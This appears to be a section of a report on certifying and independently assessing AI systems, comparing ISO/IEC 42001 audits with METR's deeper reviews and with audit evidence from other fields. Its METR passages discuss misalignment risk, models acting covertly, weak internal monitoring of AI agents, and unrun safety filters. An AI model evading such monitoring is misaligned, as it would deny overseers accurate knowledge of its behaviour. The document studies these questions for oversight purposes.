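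The auditor also searches for accounts that received several refunds just below €100, and asks the engineers whether the assistant can compensate customers in any other way, which is how the auditor learns of the vouchers. A night-shift reviewer explains, without a manager in the room, what happens when the queue gets long. Finally, the auditor asks for the results of the firm's test with planted false claims, learns that reviewers stopped 35 of 50, and asks what the firm changed afterwards. The notes record how the auditor drew the sample and which refunds it included, so a colleague could repeat the work.

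The strong trail might take half a day, or a tenth of stage 2. The auditors could follow it for perhaps three or four safeguards and would have to choose those that protect against the most serious risks. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which kind of trail the auditors followed.

### What 25 records can show

If 25 randomly chosen refunds all have a proper approval, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence, by the formula for clean tests. At 10,000 requests a month, that would be about 1,100 failures. If reviewers failed to open the photo for 2% of claims, a random sample of 25 claims would include none of them about 60% of the time, so the auditor would probably miss the problem.

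Some of this sampling is unnecessary when the records are electronic. A computer can check all 120,000 requests from a year for a missing approver in seconds. Auditors should save sampling for matters that need judgement, such as whether the approver was right to approve the payment.

The 11% figure applies only if the auditor drew the records at random. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "appropriate sampling" but sets no minimum number and no method, so the sample doesn't have to be random. The 2018 edition of ISO 19011, ISO's general guide to auditing, describes both statistical sampling and judgement-based sampling, in which auditors choose records using their knowledge and experience. An auditor using judgement at the refund firm might choose refunds from Sunday nights, from the week after a model update, or handled by a reviewer who approved 900 claims in a day.

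Judgement-based sampling is often the better way to find a problem. Suppose reviewers skip the photo for 1% of all claims but for 20% of those on Sunday nights. A random sample of 25 records from the whole year has a 22% chance of including a skipped photo, while a random sample of 25 from Sunday nights has a chance above 99%. But the auditor can't calculate a failure rate for the whole year from records chosen this way. If the Sunday-night records are all in order, that is reassuring only about Sunday nights, and reviewers may skip more photos on Monday mornings.

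An auditor with enough time should therefore select some records by judgement and others at random, and report the two sets of results separately. Records the client picks are of little use in either sample.

At the closing meeting, the auditors must explain to the firm that sampling introduces uncertainty, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so. ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't require the same disclaimer on the certificate, which is the document customers see.

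### Grading the findings

A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. Several minor nonconformities on the same issue can add up to a major one. The grading involves judgement, but at the refund firm it might look like this:

| What the auditors find | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One refund has no approver because an engineer switched off the approval step for an hour during a fault | Minor | An isolated lapse |
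| The approval step has been off for three months and nobody has noticed | Major | Serious doubt that the firm controls its refunds |
| Wrongful refunds have been far above the firm's limit for four months and managers have done nothing | Major | The firm measures the problem but doesn't act on it |
| Reviewers approve claims in four seconds, and the procedure doesn't describe what a review involves | Possibly none | The auditors may have no clear requirement to cite |

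The last case can be the most frustrating for an auditor, because each nonconformity must refer to a specific requirement, either in the standard or in the firm's own procedures. If the procedure tells reviewers to open the customer's photo and the delivery record, four-second approvals clearly violate it. If it tells them only to "consider each claim", the auditor may have to record an "opportunity for improvement", which the firm can ignore. A firm with precise procedures therefore risks more findings than a firm with vague ones. A determined auditor could still cite clause 8.1, which requires the firm to monitor how effective its safeguards are, and ask how it knows that such quick reviews catch anything.

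The auditors aren't allowed to suggest the cause of a nonconformity or how to correct it, so the firm has to work out both itself. For the approval step that was off for three months, the firm has to switch it back on, find out why nobody noticed, and perhaps add an alert.

### The certification decision

The auditors recommend whether to certify the firm, but other people at the certifier decide, which gives the certifier a chance to catch a careless or overly friendly auditor. However, those decision-makers work mainly from the audit report and the firm's response, so they may not be able to tell a weak audit trail from a strong one if both appear as "25 records sampled".

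The certifier must verify that the firm has corrected any major nonconformities before granting the certificate. If it can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For minor nonconformities, the certifier need only accept the firm's plan to correct them, so the firm can receive its certificate before it has corrected them.

Auditors can also verify a fix by reviewing documents the firm sends. A screenshot showing that the approval step is on again would prove little about whether it stays on for the next three months. A list of refunds from the following four weeks, naming who approved each one, would be better evidence.

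### Surveillance between full audits

The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. It needn't cover the whole management system, but the auditors must look at earlier nonconformities, complaints, internal audits, changes, progress towards the firm's objectives and how the firm advertises its certificate.

In those 12 months, the assistant handles 2.4 million conversations, and the supplier may update the language model several times. The certifier's contract must require the firm to promptly report any change that could affect whether its management system still meets the standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives examples such as new owners, new managers and major changes to processes, but not a new version of a model, so the firm could reasonably assume it needn't report one.

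The certifier can also carry out an audit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint or a change. A shop that finds hundreds of wrongful refusals could therefore complain to the certifier as well as to the refund firm. If the firm has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, the certifier must suspend the certificate. If the firm doesn't fix the problem in the time allowed, usually no more than six months, the certifier must withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope.

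### CEDAR-42001: the gap between conformity and assurance

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University tried to show how much a list of conforming requirements can leave out. For *CEDAR-42001*, published in June 2026, they invented Meridian Robotics, a company that runs a fleet of mobile robots, and wrote documents to serve as its audit evidence. Meridian has a reliable emergency stop and tested braking distances, but it doesn't monitor how well its AI models perform in use. Its Statement of Applicability also lists some safeguards as in place without evidence that they operate.

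The researchers answered all 159 audit questions from these documents. Meridian conformed on 143, and the other 16 resulted in seven major nonconformities, eight minor ones and one opportunity for improvement.

They then scored the practice behind each answer from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. Meridian did best on traceability, meaning documented evidence (2.78 on average), and on putting practices into operation (2.72). It did worse on monitoring (1.86) and on coordination between the parts of the system (1.65). The researchers classed a practice as "high assurance" if its scores for monitoring, improvement and coordination averaged at least 2.5. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers (34.3%) reached this level. Under four alternative definitions, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

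These percentages don't measure how common the gap is among real companies. Meridian is fictional, and the researchers set the thresholds themselves and wrote the weak monitoring into the evidence before they scored it. They also didn't test whether other assessors would give the same scores. A low score means that evidence is missing, and the safeguard may still work. Meridian couldn't have been certified in this state, because a certifier would first have had to verify corrections for all seven major nonconformities.

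The study is more convincing as an illustration of what an audit focuses on. Of the 159 questions, 127 concerned Meridian's governance in general, and only 32 concerned a particular part of the robots' operation, such as sensors, communications, decision-making or human supervision. An auditor who worked through the clauses evenly would spend about four-fifths of the time on the organisation.

The researchers also applied their questions to a real accident. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then began to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. From the public record, they could assess 51 of the 159 questions, and they recorded nonconformities for 50.

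That result is weak evidence about whether an audit would have prevented the accident. The researchers already knew what had gone wrong, and public investigations concentrate on failures, so some of the 108 questions they couldn't assess may cover things Cruise did well. Cruise also couldn't have held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the time, because the standard came out two months after the accident.

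Still, the case shows that the grade of a finding gives little information about the problem itself. The researchers graded both Cruise's incomplete communication about the accident and the robotaxi's decision to move as major nonconformities. Cruise could address the communication problem with clearer duties and a review of what it tells regulators, but the robotaxi's decision-making would need engineering work and tests. An auditor who reported only "two major nonconformities" would omit the fact most important to pedestrians, that one of them concerned how the robotaxi decides when to move.

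### What the certificate means

An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that a certifier found sufficient evidence, mostly from samples, that the management system met the standard within the stated scope. It is good evidence that the refund firm has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and can produce records for an outsider, but it isn't evidence that the assistant makes few mistakes, that every refund followed the rules or that the firm obeys the law. ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes a note that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

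The certificate also doesn't have to show the number of audit days, the size of the samples or any minor nonconformities that were open at the time. Most of this is in the audit report, which the certifier must treat as confidential. A buyer can ask the refund firm for a copy, and a firm with a good report has good reason to share it.

Defenders of certification reply that a management audit was never meant to test products, which is right as a description of the rules. Firms may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, and ISO/IEC 42006 treats product certification as a separate activity that can use a management certificate. There is also a practical reason to keep management audits and product tests separate, since test results go out of date with each model update.

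But the defence works only if buyers understand the certificate in the same way. A shop that asks the refund firm for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mainly wants to know whether the assistant will lose its money or drive away its customers. If the shop's questionnaire has a single box for "AI safety", the certificate will probably count as the answer. ServiceNow's reference to "certified AI services" shows that sellers can encourage this reading.

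The rulebook itself can be misread. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification demonstrates that a management system is "capable of consistently achieving its stated policy and objectives". If the refund firm's stated objective is to treat all customers fairly, a buyer could easily conclude that an auditor has confirmed the firm treats them fairly.

Quality management has had the same problem for much longer. ISO and the International Accreditation Forum issued a joint statement explaining that ISO 9001 sets requirements for a company's management system, not for its products, which suggests that some buyers had confused the two. Direct evidence of how buyers interpret AI certificates would be more useful, but little exists because the market is so young.

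Besides looking at the certificate, a shop can protect itself by asking the refund firm how many wrongful refunds the assistant pays, how many valid claims it refuses, how many cases the firm checked, and who checked them. The firm should already have most of this information, because clause 9.1 requires it to measure its results. If it can't supply the information, it may not be measuring those results properly, a problem the certificate didn't show.

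## Independent assessment with deeper access

The refund firm would answer a shop's questions with its own figures, and certification auditors would probably accept them too. An outsider who wants to know whether the safeguards work has to check how the firm arrived at those figures, which takes more access than the audit rules guarantee.

### What an assessor needs

An assessor first needs access to the system. With a test copy of the refund assistant, connected to the same payment rules as the real one, the assessor can submit false claims and see which ones it pays.

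Complete logs matter because a description of a safeguard can be wrong. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. An assessor who read only the description would probably have assumed that the filters covered those platforms. Comparing the number of conversations with the number the filters had checked would have revealed the gap.

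An assessor can learn things from interviews that nobody logged. At the refund firm, support staff know that older customers give up on valid claims, and engineers know that the assistant can issue vouchers. The assessor should choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager present. The assessor also needs unpublished test results, because a firm that ran five sets of tests may show outsiders only the best one.

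The firm can still influence the result if it picks the tests. Rerunning its 3,000 old claims would show nothing about AI-generated photos if none of those claims included one. And if the firm can block publication, a shop that finds no report can't tell whether nobody did an assessment or the firm blocked a report that found a problem.

Preparing for an assessor can itself expose failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the fourth of its unauthorised-access incidents this way.

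### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels are designed for "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. They differ mainly in how much the assessor has to accept on the company's word.

| Level | What an assessor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
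|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | How well the company manages its risks as a whole, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | The same across all relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
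| AAL-4 | The same, and that the company has not deceived the assessor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues put current practice at the first level because most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers that give outside assessors more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and these developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments.

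The top two levels need techniques and organisations that don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and early trials to make them feasible and affordable. One difficulty is probably that nearly all the evidence comes from computers the company controls. To rule out deception, an assessor would have to establish that the logs are complete, that the model under test is the one in use, and that the company isn't running another model elsewhere. Volkswagen deceived its regulators for years even though they had the actual cars.

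Deception about payments is easier to detect than deception about what a model did inside a developer's own network. If the refund firm deleted entries from its own log, the shops' bank statements would still show the money leaving. An assessor has no such outside record of the model's actions.

Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and these organisations could gain from demand for deeper audits. However, the paper rates the best current practice at the lowest level, which does not make their own work look good.

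### METR's October review of Anthropic

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concluded that misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings. It based this on eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed throughout a model's behaviour.

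Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the internal version of the report, which gave them a fuller account than the public had but was still written by Anthropic.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Reviewers who know about a veto may write more cautiously even if it is never used, but the findings show little sign of caution.

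The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

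The review therefore provides only weak support for Anthropic's safeguards, even though the reviewers agree with Anthropic about the risk. The refund firm could be in a similar position if it paid few wrongful refunds because few fraudsters had discovered the assistant. An assessor could truthfully report a low risk, but the risk would rise once someone posted a working trick on a forum. Limited capabilities also protect only temporarily, because developers keep building more capable models. The reviewers assessed the models of 15 July, and METR published their review 14 weeks later.

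METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May on another section of an earlier risk report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, but it found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on its own tests of the model, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

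A certifier's decision to grant or refuse a certificate cannot convey a finding such as "probably safe, though not for the reasons the company gives". A buyer would need the assessor's reasoning too.

### More access and less published evidence in November

METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters for safety because faster development leaves less time to test safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees for eleven weeks. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams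 Building AI* (2026) points out that they still couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

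The assessors in November therefore had more information than those in October but could disclose less of it. Commercial secrecy is a reasonable motive for some redactions, especially when publication might speed up a race that worries both organisations. But the redactions leave outsiders dependent on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledges.

Deeper access revealed an estimate that the public report had obscured. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),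 METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

However, METR didn't fully control what it examined. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

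Deep access doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

### Assessors inside the company

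On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wants outsiders to understand its systems about as well as it does, without publishing details that could help malicious actors or competitors. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the main terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally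 privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These are better terms than METR had for either review. The November assessment began in August, before the announcement, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public. It isn't yet clear how much the narrower categories will help, because a broad reading of "model architecture" could still cover a lot of evidence.

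In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. METR, for example, sets its own priorities, but only within one selected training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

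METR found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

When Anthropic first promised such access in September, its chief executive compared it to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges also traces some of METR's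 funding, through another organisation, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

The comparison with banks fails most clearly on authority. A bank can't remove its supervisor after a critical report, but Anthropic can end METR's access. No law would prevent this, although the embarrassment it would cause Anthropic gives METR some protection.

Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. But METR still depends on Anthropic for the access this kind of assessment requires, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

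METR's published work is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. It called one risk report inadequate in May and another "far from adequate" in October, and it prominently disclosed the November redactions. However, it agreed each time that the risk was low. That may well be correct, but without seeing the evidence, a reader can't rule out that METR was being too friendly.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the assessors. Companies would then find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. By this test, the October review does better than the November one, even though the October review's evidence is thinner.

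Cotra also doubts that anyone can properly "verify" companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague and the science is too young. Cotra argues that assessors should instead investigate open questions rather than check off a list. This is a serious objection to certifying frontier developers against such claims soon. It applies much less to the refund firm, because an outsider can count wrongful refunds.

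### What a certifiable standard could adopt

A standard couldn't require every firm to have an assessment like METR's, which took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 140 working days. If an outside assessor costs €1,500 a day, the assessment would cost €210,000, more than twice what wrongful refunds cost the refund firm's shops in a year. METR (2025) said its risk assessment work alone could use about $5 million in 2026.

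But a standard could adopt four elements of such assessments on a smaller scale. These rough estimates assume €500 a day for the firm's own engineers and six updates of the language model a year:

| Element | What the refund firm would have to accept | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum access | The assessor reads all logs and test results, uses a test copy of the assistant and picks staff to interview | €6,500 (four engineer days and three assessor days) |
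| Tests the assessor chooses | The assessor checks 1,000 random payments and writes 300 new false claims | €11,000 (about seven assessor days) |
| Expiry of findings | Findings about the model lapse after an update until the assessor reruns the 300 claims | €4,500 (half an assessor day per update) |
| Published limits | The assessor publishes a page on what the assessment did not cover | €750 (half an assessor day) |

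The total is about €23,000 a year. At the same daily rate, the seven auditor days for certification would cost €10,500, so the deeper assessment would roughly triple what the firm pays for outside scrutiny in a year with a full audit. A firm with 300 employees could afford this, since it already needs two full-time employees to approve refunds. A start-up with five employees might not be able to, and a standard could reasonably require less of it if its product could do little harm.

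A requirement could easily specify minimum access, for example: "The organisation shall give the assessor read-only access to all records of the system's actions in the past 12 months." This is objectively verifiable, as ISO's drafting rules require. The firm would have to protect its customers' privacy, so the estimate includes engineers' time to remove names. The firm also can't grant access to a supplier's language model, so examining how the supplier trained the model would require a separate assessment of that company.

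Tests chosen by the assessor would improve the evidence most, but one assessor may write much easier claims than another, making two firms' results hard to compare. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, raises a similar concern in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A standard could fix the number and broad types of claims, let the assessor write them, and require the assessor to keep them so that a second assessor can repeat the test.

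Deciding when findings should expire is harder. Brundage and colleagues recommend stating the assumptions behind each finding and having the finding lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. If every model update triggered new access and new tests, the refund firm would pay about €105,000 a year, which is more than the wrongful refunds cost. Letting findings lapse separately would cost less. The finding that the payment software stops at €15,000 an hour doesn't depend on the language model, so it would remain valid after an update. The finding about false claims would lapse until the assessor had rerun those claims without showing them to the engineers. The firm would also have to report updates promptly, including any that its weekly tests reveal before the supplier mentions them.

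Publishing the limits of an assessment costs least and would help buyers immediately. A public page could state which version was tested, what the assessor requested but didn't get, what the firm redacted, and who chose the tests. METR's table of evidence it couldn't discuss is a good model. Certifiers currently have to keep audit reports confidential, so their contracts would need to allow for this page. The assessor should publish how many false claims worked but leave out their wording, because fraudsters could copy it. A firm that published the page voluntarily might look worse than a competitor that published nothing, which is a good reason to require it from every certified firm.

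## Auditors' honesty and the record of certification in other fields

An assessor who sees all of the refund firm's records may still write a lenient report to keep the firm as a client. The firm chooses and pays its certification body, and can switch to a competitor when the contract ends. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids the certifier from also selling the firm advice, but doesn't change this arrangement. A certifier known to be strict may therefore lose business to a more lenient one.

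Certifiers also have reasons to be honest. A certifier that approves a firm shortly before a scandal could lose its reputation and its accreditation. Some of the best evidence on which incentive is stronger comes from pollution audits in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and send the readings to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a two-year reform with four parts:

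- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work;
- staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The other plants kept the usual system. Near the end of the second year, the same colleges made unannounced visits to a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

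| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee for an audit | About 24,000 rupees ($480) | 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings for airborne particles that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings just below the limit in the repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the usual system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particles, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Many auditors had probably never taken the samples, because the usual fee was well below the cost of collecting and analysing them. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the reform did more than attract honest firms.

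The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). The improvement was mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of this difference came from a few extreme readings, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1%.

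An honest report put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, and did so far less often for small excesses. A certifier can only withdraw a certificate, so honest AI audits might change companies' behaviour less.

Gujarat already had rules for auditors much like those for ISO certifiers. Audit teams needed qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Auditors still misreported 29% of readings, which suggests that such rules achieve little if the plant pays the auditor and nobody repeats the measurements.

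Nobody can tell how much each part of the reform contributed, because the plants received all four together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still misreport if nobody checked the readings, and checks would be less effective if plants could still pick an auditor known for leniency.

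3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how the researchers then promoted their findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

### Who pays, who returns and who has training

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared each factory's audits with one another, so lasting differences between factories, such as size and industry, couldn't explain the results.

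Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They recorded 8% fewer when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Teams of women recorded about 6% more than teams of men, and mixed teams about 7% more. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses recorded about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two. Graduate degrees made no clear difference.

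These effects look small next to those in Gujarat, but the two studies measured different things. Short and colleagues showed that paying clients get milder reports, but nobody went back to the factories to count the violations that even the strictest auditors had missed. Short and colleagues also mention a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 to SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

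ISO/IEC 42006 requires AI auditors to have a degree-level education but as little as 24 hours of audit training. If the finding on factory auditors' training also holds for AI auditors, more hours on practical skills, such as drawing a sample from a payment log, would improve audits more than stricter rules on degrees.

*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary of the research in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that the results support rotating auditors and not letting the audited company pay them. Rotation does slow audits, because a returning auditor already knows the site. Auditors' training and the monitoring programme's approach also matter, as well as strictness. In a second paper based on thousands of audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when the auditors were well trained or the programme was cooperative, and especially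 when both were true.

### The allegations against Delve

Companies often prepare for audits with software that collects evidence and drafts documents. Delve, founded in 2023 by two students who had left MIT, sold an AI product that did this and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, an anonymous writer called deepdelver accused the company in *Delve* (2026) of faking evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. Deepdelver alleged that audit firms then approved the reports without real checks, and that Delve told clients they complied fully even though it had skipped major requirements.

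According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations concern SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, not ISO/IEC 42001. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's security and related safeguards. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* describes a further allegation that different clients received identical audit reports.

Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. The website Infinity Compliance reports that Delve blamed a malicious actor who had posed as a customer. Delve's chief executive apologised for shortcomings during rapid growth, and promised clients a new network of auditors and free repeat audits. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it in April, though this doesn't prove the allegations. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on them.

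Dated drafts would be a better test of the main allegation than similar wording. Templates could well explain identical descriptions of what a SOC 2 audit involves, but not an auditor's conclusion dated before the client had supplied its evidence.

Whatever the truth about Delve, its business model creates two risks that also apply to ISO/IEC 42001 audits. If the company that prepares the evidence also recommends the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please both that company and the client. The auditor may also see only what the software displays. At the refund firm, an auditor could reduce the second risk by getting the list of payments from the finance department rather than from a compliance dashboard.

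IANS warns that when an audit report is false, legal liability may fall on the customers that relied on the flawed certificate.

### Do certified organisations do better?

Even an honest audit is useful to a buyer only if certified organisations get better results. It is hard to establish that certification causes better results because well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, which researchers call a selection effect. If certified factories have fewer accidents, they may have had fewer before certification too.

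Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied the quality standard ISO 9001 in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. They paired each company that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't, using data such as injury costs in the previous two years. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

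Matching can only account for differences recorded in the data. A company may seek ISO 9001 because a large customer demands it, and that customer's orders could explain the growth even if the company works as before. None of these outcomes shows whether the products improved, which is what a buyer would most want to know about a quality standard.

*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) compared over 3,000 US facilities that emit air pollution. Facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, after accounting for past emissions and violations. The title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and penalties. *Adoption and Outcomes of ISO 14001* (Olivier Boiral and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the wider literature. Most studies reported benefits, but many relied on questionnaires, and a manager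 who paid for certification has a reason to say it worked.

Workplace safety provides the strongest evidence. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 required procedures, and it set no maximum number of injuries. According to LRQA's *The Future in Focus*, ten certifiers supplied the names of the US workplaces they had certified, just over 1,300 in all. The injury figures came from a government survey that employers are legally required to answer, so the certifiers had no control over them.

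Viswanathan and colleagues found that the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries. To isolate the effect of certification, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injuries changed over time. If a certified factory went from ten injuries a year to seven while a similar uncertified one went from ten to nine, the estimated effect of certification would be two fewer injuries a year, not three. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

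The 20% estimate may be too high or too low. A factory may hire a keen safety manager who both obtains the certificate and prevents accidents, and it might have become safer without the certificate. Employers also fill in the survey themselves, so a certified factory might report fewer injuries without having fewer. But certified factories could also keep better records and report more of their injuries, in which case the true benefit would be larger than 20%.

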